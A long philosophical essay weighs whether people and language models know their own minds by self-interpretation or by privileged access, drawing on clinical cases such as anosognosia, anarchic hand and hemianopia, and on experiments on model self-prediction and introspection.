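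Frith also changed his explanation. In his later model, the brain represents the goal of a movement, such as a hand holding an apple, and the hand's current position. It works out the commands needed to get from one to the other and uses a copy of them to predict how the movement will unfold and feel. Frith suggests that in these patients the prediction is missing or does not reach awareness, so their own movements surprise them and seem to have an outside cause. This mechanism represents limbs and sensations, not mental states, so Carruthers can say that when it fails, it supplies bad evidence to an otherwise working mindreading faculty.

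Independent evidence supports such a fault. Most people cannot tickle themselves, because the brain predicts the sensation and cancels it, but patients with passivity symptoms can. But Peters notes that faulty prediction should also make it harder to learn new movements, and these patients learn them normally. Frith also admits that the model does not obviously cover inserted thoughts. Carruthers extends it to cover them by arguing that much thinking takes place in inner speech, which patients may experience as somebody else's when prediction fails.

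Carruthers also questions dissociations in healthy people between knowing one's own mind and knowing other people's, because he thinks researchers compare badly matched tasks. Some experiments seemed to show that young children recognize what they know before they recognize what others know. But the children could remember what they had seen, while they had to infer what someone else had seen. Some brain-imaging studies likewise compared remembering one's own mental state with working out another person's. Robbins (2009), in *Guilt by dissociation*, agreed that the evidence needed a closer look but thought it premature to conclude that no dissociation exists.

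Engelbert and Carruthers (2010) cite the lack of clear cases as evidence against inner monitors. If a monitor has separate channels for beliefs and desires, some patients should be able to report what they believe but not what they want, and nobody seems to have found such a patient. Roche replies that these patients would be hard to spot. Their mindreading would take over from the broken monitor, and, like Joe, they might not notice the difference. Other people rarely contradict someone about what she wants or intends, and a person who wrongly says she intends to do something may then form the intention. The lack of known patients who fail only at reading their own minds is therefore weak evidence for the ISA theory, because inner-monitor theories can explain it too.

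### Testing the replies on stroke patients

Carruthers' appeal to lower-level faults works well for a stroke patient who sees that a stranger's arm is paralysed but denies that her own is. The theory concerns knowledge of attitudes, not knowledge of paralysis. When she tries to move her arm, her brain may predict the movement as usual, and if nothing corrects the prediction, she may experience the arm as moving. Her mindreading faculty would then receive false evidence about her and accurate visual evidence about the stranger. She could therefore judge his paralysis more accurately than her own even if the faculty worked normally.

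However, Carruthers needs evidence of the lower-level fault in each disorder, as self-tickling provides for schizophrenia. Otherwise he could explain away any patient who misjudges only herself. Stroke patients provide some of this evidence. Most of the patients in Moro and colleagues' study who misjudged only themselves were aware of their other problems, whereas a broken faculty for self-knowledge should affect more than awareness of the arm. Video replays have also helped some patients, as one would expect if they had been relying on bad evidence.

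Besharati's stories are harder to explain, because badly matched tasks probably did not cause the unaware patients' lower scores on the stories about "you". A faulty prediction of movement explains those scores only indirectly, if patients rejected the stories' premise. But the unaware patients also understood the other person less well than aware patients did, as the ISA theory predicts if the stroke damaged the shared faculty. Carruthers would then need two faults, one in the faculty and one in the evidence about the arm. Nichols and Stich also need two, because a broken monitor would not make it harder to understand someone else.

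In stories unrelated to paralysis, unaware patients did as well as healthy people when they answered questions from their own viewpoint, but much worse when they answered from other people's. This looks like the opposite dissociation, with self-knowledge spared and mindreading impaired. But the objection that the tasks are badly matched is convincing here, because a patient answering from her own viewpoint only has to say how things are, without attributing a mental state to anybody.

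Some unaware patients said they would lift a tray with both hands but then reached for its middle. If they believed at some level that the left arm would not help, they were wrong about one of their own beliefs, which is a failure of self-knowledge in the philosophers' sense. An inner monitor should have detected that belief, unless the information was available only to the systems that control movement. Carruthers can say that the belief produced no inner speech or imagery for the mindreading faculty to interpret.

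The patient could still see the reach itself as well as anyone else could. Researchers could show her a film of her own reach, with her face hidden, and a film of somebody else's, and ask what each person believed about the left arm. If she interpreted only the stranger's reach correctly, her private experience of movement might be interfering, so the films should also include some of her own reaches presented as a stranger's. If she interpreted those correctly but not the ones she knew were hers, the difference would come from her belief about whose reach it was, because the visual evidence would be the same.

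### One patient with two disobedient hands

Peters describes a woman with anarchic hand syndrome whom he thinks the ISA theory cannot easily explain. Patients with this syndrome have a hand that makes purposeful movements they can't control. At a family dinner, the woman's left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth and later grabbed her brother's ice cream, to her dismay. These patients know that the hand is theirs but deny that they meant to do what it did. Patients with utilization behaviour also act on whatever is in front of them, such as a toothbrush in a doctor's office, but they see nothing odd about it and may say they thought it was the thing to do.

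If people learn their intentions by interpreting their own behaviour, it is puzzling that patients with utilization behaviour and patients with an anarchic hand behave similarly but give such different reports. One answer is that mindreading works in both groups but receives different inner cues, such as imagery. Peters thinks it more plausible that mindreading is impaired in patients with utilization behaviour, since the disorder occurs with damage to a brain area that matters for understanding others, and their explanations are strangely impersonal. Patients with an anarchic hand seem to have intact mindreading, because they correctly pick out the movements that do not fit their other intentions.

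Anthony Marcel, however, described a man with both disorders, an anarchic left hand and utilization behaviour in the right. On Peters' account of the disorders, the man's mindreading faculty would have to be both intact and impaired. Peters concludes that people must have some other way of knowing their intentions. He does not think the theory can be defended by appealing to a fault in predicting movement, because patients with these disorders do not feel that someone else is moving their hands, as patients with passivity experiences do.

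Rimkevičius replies that the inner-monitor account faces the same problem. If the monitor is broken, it is unclear why the man has no trouble with his right hand. If mindreading compensates for the broken monitor there, it is unclear why it does not do so for the left hand. Rimkevičius also warns against drawing conclusions from one patient. Peters and Rimkevičius disagree about what the patient gets wrong. Peters counts the right hand's actions as unintended and asks why the man does not notice. Rimkevičius says the man correctly claims to intend them and wrongly denies that he intended what the left hand did. Marcel, as Peters quotes him, says only that the man was troubled by one hand and unconcerned about the other, and being unconcerned about a movement is different from claiming to have intended it.

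Peters' argument also depends on evidence from other people with utilization behaviour. He doesn't report any test of this man's mindreading. If it was intact, the answer Peters set aside could still be right, because a single mindreading faculty could receive different cues from the two hands. The case shows that the ISA theory needs a fuller account of those cues, but does not refute it.

### Do self-knowledge and mindreading vary together?

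Studies of groups provide a broader test than studies of single patients. Autism is a good test case because many autistic people have difficulty reading others, yet Nichols and Stich thought that their self-knowledge was intact. Carruthers (2009) disputed this in *How we know our own minds*, and later tested their claim with David Williams, Toby Nicholson and other colleagues.

Rimkevičius summarises three of their studies. In the first, non-autistic people with more autistic traits were worse at detecting lies than those with fewer, but equally good at other mindreading tasks. In the second, autistic people were worse at detecting lies than non-autistic people. The third compared mindreading with explicit metacognition tasks, which require people to represent their own uncertainty as such, and implicit ones, in which uncertainty need only influence what they do. Among both autistic and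 non-autistic people, those who were better at mindreading also did better on the explicit tasks. Scores on the implicit tasks were unrelated to scores on mindreading or the explicit tasks, and autistic people did as well on them as non-autistic people.

The link between explicit metacognition and mindreading is some of the best evidence for a shared faculty, because it appears only where people have to think about their own minds. The implicit tasks may depend on ordinary decision-making, which would explain why autism does not affect them. But a correlation cannot show that mindreading is the only route to self-knowledge. It would also appear if one mechanism handled both kinds of judgment and gave people direct access to their own attitudes, or if both depended on some more general skill. Moreover, Colombatto and Fleming found no link between how well people judged their own accuracy and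 how well they read others' confidence. The two findings may differ because reading confidence from someone's choices is a narrower skill than mindreading in general.

Bögl, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of heart rate feedback and autistic traits on affective mindreading*, tried to give people the same evidence about themselves and somebody else. Pairs of participants watched wheels of fortune that made them win, lose or neither. On each trial, a participant rated either their own feelings or their partner's while hearing what was supposed to be that person's heartbeat. On some trials, the researchers secretly sped it up. They reasoned that if the same faculty interprets this signal in oneself and in others, a faster heartbeat should make participants rate good outcomes as feeling better and bad ones as feeling worse, both for themselves and for their partner.

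The faster heartbeat did neither. It made participants rate their partners' feelings as more negative whatever the outcome, but had no such effect on ratings of their own. The estimated shift was 2.75 points, compared with a rise of 21.7 points for winning, and it was smaller among participants with more autistic traits. The evidence that the heartbeat affected the two ratings differently is also fragile. Two of the three criteria used to compare statistical models favoured including the difference, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.029, but the third, which penalises extra complexity most heavily, favoured leaving it out.

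Bögl and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a single mechanism, since participants could feel their own bodies and so may have given the recorded heartbeat little weight when rating themselves. This is a reasonable reading, but it means that participants did not have equal evidence about themselves and their partners. The experiment was in any case only a weak test of the ISA theory, because Carruthers holds that people can directly feel whether their own state is pleasant or unpleasant, so they need not infer it from their heartbeat. The result is also evidence against a third-person advantage, because the false signal misled participants about their partners but not about themselves.

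Animal research raises a different difficulty, which is how much self-knowledge an animal needs to judge its own chances. In *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026) had four macaques choose between two displays of moving dots. The direction of movement was hard to judge in one display, but a correct answer always earned juice. It was easy to judge in the other, but a correct answer earned juice only some of the time. To choose well, a monkey had to estimate how likely it was to judge the hard display correctly. The monkeys could do this, mainly when the judgment was not too difficult. Disrupting one small area of the prefrontal cortex with ultrasound made their choices worse but did not affect how well they judged the dots.

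Miyamoto and colleagues say that people use a similar mechanism to predict how others of similar or lower ability will perform, and a different brain network for people more able than themselves. They base this on earlier research, and their own study did not test judgments of others. The claim suggests a different direction of influence from the one Carruthers proposes. If people predict a similar person's performance by simulating their own, they use knowledge of themselves to understand others, and any mistake about themselves should carry over to their predictions. There would then be no third-person advantage in judging people of similar ability, though there could still be one in judging people of greater ability.

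Carruthers can reply that estimating one's chances does not require thinking about one's own mind. He has explained similar behaviour in animals by saying that they avoid some options because these seem less likely to succeed and make them more anxious. Miyamoto and colleagues think their monkeys did more than react to how hard the display looked. The monkeys judged the same kind of display better when they had chosen it over a good alternative than when they had chosen it over a poor one. This suggests they chose the hard task when they were likely to do well on it, but a monkey could perhaps do this by relying on how anxious it felt at that moment.

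Great apes come closer to being a counterexample. In two studies that Rimkevičius reviews, apes seemed to anticipate what someone with a false belief would do, or to take the false belief into account when helping. There is no evidence that apes can attribute false beliefs to themselves. If they cannot, they can attribute false beliefs to others but not to themselves, which the theory predicts should not happen. Rimkevičius suggests weakening the prediction to allow that mindreading evolved first and that the ability to apply it to oneself may have taken time to evolve. This would protect the theory, but it would also allow some creatures to read others' minds without being able to read their own.

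### What would count against a shared faculty

Two patterns of impairment would be hard for Carruthers to explain. In the first, a person understands other people's attitudes normally and has intact inner speech, imagery, feelings and sense of movement, but is much worse than healthy people at reporting her own attitudes. The ISA theory alone would not explain her mistakes, because both the faculty that interprets attitudes and the evidence it uses would be working. None of the stroke patients clearly fits this pattern, because their difficulty concerns an arm whose movements they may experience wrongly, and many of them also have trouble understanding other minds.

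The other pattern is a person who cannot work out what others believe or intend, despite seeing and hearing them normally, but who accurately reports her own beliefs and intentions. She would be a more serious problem for the ISA theory, which implies that she has lost the only means of knowing her own mind. She should also be easier to identify, because someone whose inner monitor has failed can use mindreading instead and appear normal, while according to Carruthers nothing can replace mindreading.

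To look for either pattern, researchers would need to ask about attitudes and give the participant the same evidence about herself and the other person. A patient could think aloud while choosing between two photographs, later listen to recordings of herself and another patient doing this, with the voices disguised, and say what each speaker had chosen and why. She should do about equally well on both recordings if she does not know which is hers. If she did worse on her own only after learning it was hers, the difference could not come from the recordings. Carruthers would then have to explain why the faculty interprets the same words differently when she believes they are her own.

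## Does worse judgment of oneself count against privileged access?

The self-interpretation theory does not predict that people judge others better than themselves, but a third-person advantage might still refute the theory's rivals. If a person has a way of knowing about herself that nobody else has, it seems odd that a stranger should ever know better. In steps, the argument is:

1. If a person has privileged access to something, she judges it at least as accurately in her own case as in other people's.
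2. People judge their own deficits and errors less accurately than other people's.
3. So people do not have privileged access to their own deficits and errors.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. In some areas, the evidence supports the claim that people judge themselves less accurately than others judge them, but learners who have just tried to recall something predict their later mistakes better than observers do. Even if the claim held in every area, the conclusion would do little to undermine privileged access.

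### What privileged access covers

*Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston, 1971) describes the common view as concerning a person's knowledge of her own mental states, such as her thoughts and feelings. An arm's movement and an argument's validity are not mental states. The common view therefore doesn't imply that the woman who told Besharati her arm was moving could tell by introspection whether it was. Similarly, a language model that overrates its own patch has misjudged some code. Only direct tests of what a model can report about its internal states would bear on privileged access.

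Roche notes that no contemporary philosopher or psychologist claims privileged access to all mental states, and that the usual exceptions include character traits, deeply repressed wishes and some of the processing behind vision. Intelligence is much more like a trait than a thought, so Vazire's finding that friends judged participants' intelligence better than the participants did does not contradict what defenders of privileged access claim.

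A person can also be wrong about her arm and still be right about what she believes. A patient who wrongly thinks her arm is moving can follow Byrne's rule from "my arm is moving" to "I believe that my arm is moving", which is true. Byrne accepts in *Introspection and Evidence* that someone can come to know her belief in this way from a false premise, and so from no evidence at all.

To extend the conclusion to beliefs and intentions, we would need people who misjudge their own attitudes while others judge them correctly. Doyle (2021), in *There's Something About Authority*, discusses a possible case from Schwitzgebel. Ralph tells everyone that men and women are equals, but his behaviour is plainly sexist. If he is sincere and his behaviour shows what he believes, his friends know one of his beliefs better than he does. Doyle points out that an implicit bias might cause the behaviour instead.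 Ralph would then be right about his belief and wrong only about why he acts as he does. Whether Ralph has a self-specific blind spot about his own mind therefore depends on how far behaviour determines what a person believes, and philosophers disagree about that too.

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in an experiment that Roche describes in detail, tested people's judgments about their own intentions. A participant and a second person, who was secretly working for the experimenters, used one mouse together to move a cursor over a screen of pictured objects. The participant heard words through headphones, some of which named an object on the screen. On certain trials, the experimenters told the second person to steer the cursor to the named object and stop there. Participants tended to say they had intended to stop on it. They claimed this more strongly the shorter the gap between the word and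 the stop, and not at all when the word came a second after the stop. On trials where the second person left them free to choose, hearing a word did not make them more likely to stop on the object it named, so the word had probably not given them a real intention.

These participants seem to have been wrong about their own intentions. But the experiment did not test whether anyone else judged those intentions better, and an onlooker who heard the same words and watched the same cursor would probably have made the same mistake. So although this is one of the clearest experiments on errors about attitudes, it does not support the premise that people judge others more accurately. It supports self-interpretation because the false claims followed a cue, timing, that an onlooker could also use. If onlookers with the same evidence had done better, judging oneself would have resembled judging others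 less.

The conclusion would also extend to attitudes if we used the same mechanism to judge our arms and our attitudes, because a fault in it would affect both judgments. Evidence from stroke patients gives this idea little support, since most of Moro's patients who misjudged only their own movement were aware of their other problems.

### An exclusive method can be a poor one

The argument also assumes that anyone with an exclusive way of knowing something will be at least as accurate about it as other people are. But a person can have privileged access without authority, and Doyle suggests that introspection might be like "an unreliable witness who will only speak to you".

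Byrne makes the same point with a clairvoyant. The winners of horse races pop into the man's head without any evidence, and he sometimes knows the result this way, but he might still be wrong most of the time. Donald Davidson argued that people's statements about their own thoughts escape the failings of conclusions drawn from evidence because they do not rest on evidence. Byrne uses the example to reply that a method using no evidence can fail in other ways.

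Stroke patients may provide a real example of exclusive access that is less accurate than observation, though it concerns the body. A patient can normally feel whether her arm is moving, and her examiner can't use that feeling. If the feeling now comes from what her brain predicts and no longer from the arm, it is less accurate than looking. In that case, exclusive access to one's body doesn't guarantee at least equal accuracy, and we have no reason to assume that exclusive access to one's mind does.

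Greater accuracy about oneself does not require an exclusive method either. Doyle observes that someone could agree with Ryle and Carruthers that people know themselves and others through the same mechanisms, but add that these mechanisms work better on oneself. Vesonder and Voss's memory experiment fits this description because the learners' advantage came from evidence that listeners could use too.

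Some definitions make superior accuracy part of privileged access. On the common view, as Alston describes it, a person's knowledge of her own mind is both different in kind from other people's knowledge of it and superior to theirs. If privileged access requires both, a person who judges her own thoughts less accurately than other people do lacks it by definition. But her lower accuracy would refute only the claim of superiority, and her knowledge could still come from a method that nobody else can use.

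If others can judge a person's thoughts better than she can, how much this damages her authority depends on what authority requires. In a reply to Carruthers' essay, Jordi Fernández took authority to mean only that people are more reliable about their own thoughts than about other people's. Carruthers thought this too weak. He asked whether anyone would call people authoritative if they were right about themselves 25% of the time and about others 20% of the time, or even 80% and 75%. He denies authority only in the stronger sense that others cannot normally overrule what a person says about her own thoughts, and he regards the question of comparative accuracy as entirely open. Carruthers, the leading defender of self-interpretation, therefore does not rest his case on people being worse judges of themselves.

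Doyle spells out a version of the stronger sense. If someone says that their friend Tom is upset about a baseball result, a listener who knows that Tom dislikes baseball can reject the statement without explaining the mistake. If Tom says that he wants coffee, a listener who rejects this needs more than evidence that he never drinks it. The listener also needs grounds for some explanation of how Tom went wrong, such as confusion, drunkenness or a wish to fit in. Tom would keep this authority even if he were often wrong, since listeners would just have such an explanation more often. A patient's brain damage may provide one. A healthy person's record of misjudging her own arguments does not by itself explain why she would be wrong about what she wants.

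Another respondent, Georges Rey, objected that mistakes do not show that an ability is missing. People who are concentrating on one thing often fail to see another in plain view, and nobody concludes that their eyes are defective. Rey thinks only failure across the board, with attention controlled, would show that people cannot introspect. Carruthers replied that the pattern of mistakes supports his theory, not their number. He says people go wrong about themselves when they have cues that would mislead them about others, and that no other theory predicts this. Rey can still explain any particular mistake by inattention, but only after the fact.

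### How much the advantage should change anyone's mind

Accuracy can still be indirect evidence about method, if a third-person advantage is more likely on one account than on the other. Suppose that someone is undecided between self-interpretation and privileged access and gives each a probability of 0.5. She would expect to find a third-person advantage with probability 0.6 if people know themselves by self-interpretation, and with probability 0.5 if they have privileged access. When she learns that there is such an advantage, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her how probable self-interpretation now is:

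> (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.55

Someone might start out 50% confident in self-interpretation, and think that worse judgment of oneself than of others has a probability of 0.6 if self-interpretation is true and 0.5 if people have privileged access. Finding it would then raise her confidence in self-interpretation to about 55%. These numbers are only an illustration, but there are good reasons to keep 0.6 and 0.5 close together. Self-interpretation leads to a third-person advantage only with a further assumption, such as a motive to misread oneself, and a defender of privileged access can usually make the same assumption. Nichols and Stich even treat patients who fail only when judging themselves as evidence for an inner monitor. Someone impressed by how much more evidence people have about themselves might put the first number below the second. With 0.4 and 0.5,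 the same finding would lower the probability of self-interpretation to about 44%.

Many studies do not add up to a strong case unless each provides separate evidence. Five independent findings, each with a probability of 0.6 under self-interpretation and 0.5 under privileged access, would raise the probability of self-interpretation from 50% to about 71%. But much of the uncertainty is about whether either theory, with its extra assumptions, predicts any advantage in judging others over oneself. Once one group of patients has shown that people can have this advantage, both accounts will allow for it, and a similar result from a similar group should count for much less than the first did.

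A study in which people and onlookers make the same mistakes is stronger evidence against privileged access than one in which onlookers judge better. Suppose the probability that people make the same mistakes about themselves and others from the same cues is 0.8 if self-knowledge is self-interpretation, and 0.4 if people have privileged access, since they might sometimes not use their inner monitor. Finding this pattern would then raise someone's confidence in self-interpretation from 50% to about 67%.

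### Losing sight without noticing

Visual loss is the hardest case for a defender of privileged access, because the defender can less easily say that the person is wrong about something outside her mind. Many philosophers think that people know their current experiences better than anything else. On acquaintance accounts, people are directly aware of some of their own mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these accounts are most plausible for sensations, since many philosophers see no difference between how a sensation seems and how it is. If half of someone's visual experience disappeared, she should surely notice.

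*When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on people who are unaware of having lost some or all of their sight. One common condition is hemianopia, or blindness in half of the visual field after brain damage. Across studies, 19%, 41%, 55%, 62%, 85% and 88% of these patients were unaware of it. Timing may explain part of the spread. The study that found 19% tested patients within a week of a stroke, while the one that found 62% tested them within 24 hours, before they had had much chance to discover the loss. Changes in method may matter as well, since the two highest figures date from 1963 and 1986 and the two lowest from 2015 and 2024. The 62% figure is the best support for the conclusion that more than half of patients are unaware at first, because that study tested early and excluded people with psychiatric disorders.

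Most of these patients do not insist that they can see, and they often accept the loss once a clinician shows it to them on a visual field test, although some remain unaware for months. They are therefore unlikely to be denying the loss in order to cope with it. Those who accept it learn about their own vision from the same evidence that convinces the clinician.

Eye disease can have similar effects. In a study of 153 people with age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina, 56% did not know that they had blind areas in their central vision, some as wide as a hand at arm's length. About half of people with the most common form of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, do not know that they have it. The glaucoma figure is weaker evidence, because people can be unaware of the disease when they have not yet lost much sight.

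Anton syndrome, in which people are totally blind but unaware of it, is rare. Seneca described Harpaste, a woman who suddenly went blind and kept asking her attendant to move her because her rooms were too dark. A modern patient, asked about a comb in front of him, described it as a small exercise book. When the examiner suggested that the image might come from memory, the patient insisted that he saw the book.

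Michel and colleagues propose that noticing a loss of vision takes three steps. A person has to form an expectation of what normal vision would give her, compare it with the input from her eyes, and judge from any mismatch that her vision is at fault. If the comparison shows no mismatch, she goes on believing that she sees well.

Each step can fail. The damage that blinds a patient may also destroy her ability to imagine or remember seeing in that part of space, so she has no expectation to compare with the gap. In a slow disease such as glaucoma, a patient's expectations may decline along with her sight. In some cases of Anton syndrome, the patient may mistake mental images for sight. Images alone would not explain this mistake, since people with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid hallucinations after losing their sight but know that they are blind. Judgment may also be poor in general.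 Patients who were unaware of their half-field blindness were more overconfident when solving riddles than patients who knew about theirs, though they may have been overconfident before the stroke.

On this account, people should notice a partial loss more easily than a complete one, because a mismatch requires some working vision. Several patients became aware of their loss only as their sight began to return. One man was unaware that he had lost his colour vision until it came back over two months. These cases fit the account well, but they are few, and Michel and colleagues already knew of them when they proposed it. Recovering patients have also had weeks to fail at everyday tasks, and those failures might have made them aware of the loss.

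### Can anyone introspect an experience that is not there?

A defender of privileged access can reply that the absence of an experience is not itself an experience. A woman who is blind on her left side has no experience of blankness there to examine or misdescribe. She may accurately report everything she does experience, all of it on the right. To discover that something is missing, she has to remember what she used to see or work out what she ought to see, and defenders don't claim privileged access to either.

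The man who lost his colour vision fits this reply well. When doctors showed him coloured objects, he said they were all greyish, which was probably a correct report of his experience. When they pointed out that he was failing to see colours, he blamed poor lighting, so his mistake was about his eyesight and the room. Harpaste may also have noticed the darkness but been wrong about its cause.

The three-step account is compatible with privileged access to current experience. Michel and colleagues say that noticing a change requires access to one's current perceptual states, as well as memory, comparison and inference. They conclude that patients learn of their loss by finding out what they can and cannot do, in line with inferential theories of self-knowledge. This convincingly explains how people learn that they have lost an ability, but it does not show that they need inference to know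 the experiences they still have.

The reply is less successful with patients who say that they see something. A patient who has a mental image of an exercise book and says he sees one has mistaken one kind of experience for another. If he has no image, he is reporting an experience that does not exist. In *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, Macpherson (2010) tries to limit the significance of such cases by comparing introspection with perception. Some philosophers hold that seeing a cup and hallucinating one are different kinds of state, even if the person cannot tell them apart, so hallucinations do not undermine what people know by seeing. Macpherson rejects this view of perception but defends a similar one about introspecting experiences. On her view, someone who introspects an experience she has knows that she has it, and a blind patient's mistake does not undermine this knowledge.

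Macpherson does not think that knowing one has experiences depends on how often introspection gets things right. She imagines that everyone else on Earth is a "zombie", a being that works just like a person but has no experiences and wrongly believes that it does. Most introspective judgments would then be false, but she thinks she could still know that she had experiences. *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation* (2015) also argues that Anton syndrome does not support scepticism about the reliability of introspection.

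Macpherson's theory preserves self-knowledge but does little to support the authority of self-reports. The blind patient is as convinced of seeing as a sighted person is, so a listener can't tell from conviction or sincerity which of them to believe. Her theory is also open to the objection that it explains how people could have self-knowledge but not how they could check that they have it.

Researchers could test the reply that patients lack only knowledge of a change. They could ask patients who are blind in the left half of their visual field whether their vision has changed and, separately, what they can see on their left now. If privileged access to current experience works normally, many patients should miss the change but correctly report seeing nothing on the left. Patients who claim to see things there would be wrong about their present experience, and a failure of memory would not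 explain the error.

Even if the result counted against privileged access, it would do little to support Carruthers. He accepts direct access to sensory experiences, so a patient who misreports what she is now seeing is as much a problem for him as for someone who believes in an inner monitor. Michel and colleagues also report no comparison with how these patients judge other people's sight. A patient who does not know that she is blind on the left might watch a recording of a stranger missing every light on that side and immediately say that he cannot see there. That would be a third-person advantage, but she would have evidence about the stranger's sight that she did not yet have about her own.

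## Do language models have information about themselves that an outside observer lacks?

When a patient misjudges her own arm and an onlooker judges it correctly, the two almost never have the same evidence, so it is hard to tell whether she has a way of knowing about herself that he lacks. Language models allow a more direct test. Researchers can record how a model behaves, train a second model on that record, and ask both to predict what the first will do next. If the first model predicts itself better, it may be using internal information that the record leaves out.

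The cross-model test checks whether a model is more accurate about itself than a second model is about it. A model that passes may have privileged access without authority, since it can be more accurate than the second model and still be wrong about itself most of the time.

The first model can also do better for less interesting reasons. It may be better at prediction in general, which researchers can check by swapping the roles. The two models may also have different tendencies. Suppose both must predict which animal the first model would name if asked, and each answers with the animal it would be likely to name itself. The first model will often be right and the second often wrong, but a closely related model would do nearly as well without any access to the first.

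### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to predict a property of the answer each would give to a prompt, such as its second character or whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be even. The models had to predict immediately, without written reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately to see how each model actually answered.

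Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model to predict its own behaviour, using 30,000 examples, and tested it on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama reached 48.5% on itself, while GPT-4o, trained on the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama only 31.8% of the time. Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

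The trained models also had some information about how likely their different answers were, although their training examples contained only the most likely one. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". On a task like this, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 23.0 points for untrained models, 21.3 for models trained on another model's behaviour and 8.7 for models trained on their own.

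Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model, which they had already trained to predict its own behaviour, on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it answered other prompts. Without further training in self-prediction, it predicted its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on a memorised description of its earlier behaviour, it would have predicted the old answers more often.

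Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by beginning to answer the question. If it is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it arrives internally at "Fuji" and then picks out the "u". This resembles Gareth Evans' account of how Anna finds out whether she believes it will rain, since the model considers the original question and needs no evidence about itself. It would also explain why the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. A model probably cannot work out a text of that length internally before it answers.

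The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their own answers. Llama predicted its own reactions correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's reactions and 50% for guessing. This result is more relevant to the self-correction blind spot than the result about second characters, because it concerns how a model treats an answer it has already given.

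### A model is always most like itself

Binder and colleagues swapped the roles but did not control for how similar the two models were. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built their experiment around this problem. They chose grammar because a language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can measure directly which of two sentences it favours:

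> preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model directly, with questions such as which of two sentences is better English. If a model's answers are based on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. They compared the answers of each of 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with the probabilities of every model, including its own. Some of the models differed only in the random seed used in training.

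The models answered the grammar questions well, so they understood them. But on the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than those of nearly identical models. Once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than similarity alone would predict. The same thing happened when the models had to choose the likelier next word, even in strings of random words where no choice was correct.

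Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training, so the two results do not contradict each other. But Song's result does leave open how much of Llama's lead over GPT-4o came from GPT-4o being a very different model.

A later experiment included more closely related models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, such as the names of cities. They scored the descriptions out of 100 on how well they matched reference descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own patterns, and Qwen3-8B, from another developer, scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers first trained it to translate the smaller model's activity into its own format.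 But two models closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1.

Li and colleagues interpret a model's advantage over unrelated models in explaining its own activity as privileged access. But they gave every explainer that activity, so all of them had the evidence. The advantage here means that a model can learn to read activity more easily in a familiar format, and the sibling models' scores suggest that the format does not have to be exactly its own.

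The same doubt applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict what it will do in other cases. For comparison, some explanations were replaced with ones from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family of models, even when the other model was stronger. But the replacements always came from outside the family, and two unrelated models can reach the same answer for different reasons. Explanations from another model in the same family would be a stricter comparison.

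A control for similarity can't rule out that a model learns about its habits by looking inward. A perfect copy would predict the original's habits as well as the original does, because it has the same habits, even if both made their predictions by looking inward. The copy would be at a disadvantage only about something true of the original at that moment, such as a setting that researchers have changed or a disturbance they have added to its activity.

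### The thermometer problem

A chatbot's sampling temperature is a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan (2025) reported that a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from it whether its temperature was high or low. They counted this as introspection because the temperature had helped to cause the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he says he has a fever, his fever helped cause a correct report, but he learned of it in the same way as anyone else in the room. They propose that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an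 outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a factual, a "crazy" or an unspecified sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2, and to report whether the temperature was high or low. Every model almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. When models judged the temperature of sentences that they or other models had written, none did better than chance, and a model that had just written a sentence did no better than a different model reading it.

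The first of these results is convincing, but the second is a weak test of privileged access, because when nobody can do a task, an insider has little room to do better. A model's network also has no direct record of its temperature, which is applied only after the network has calculated how likely each word is. The network then receives the chosen word, which an outsider can also see.

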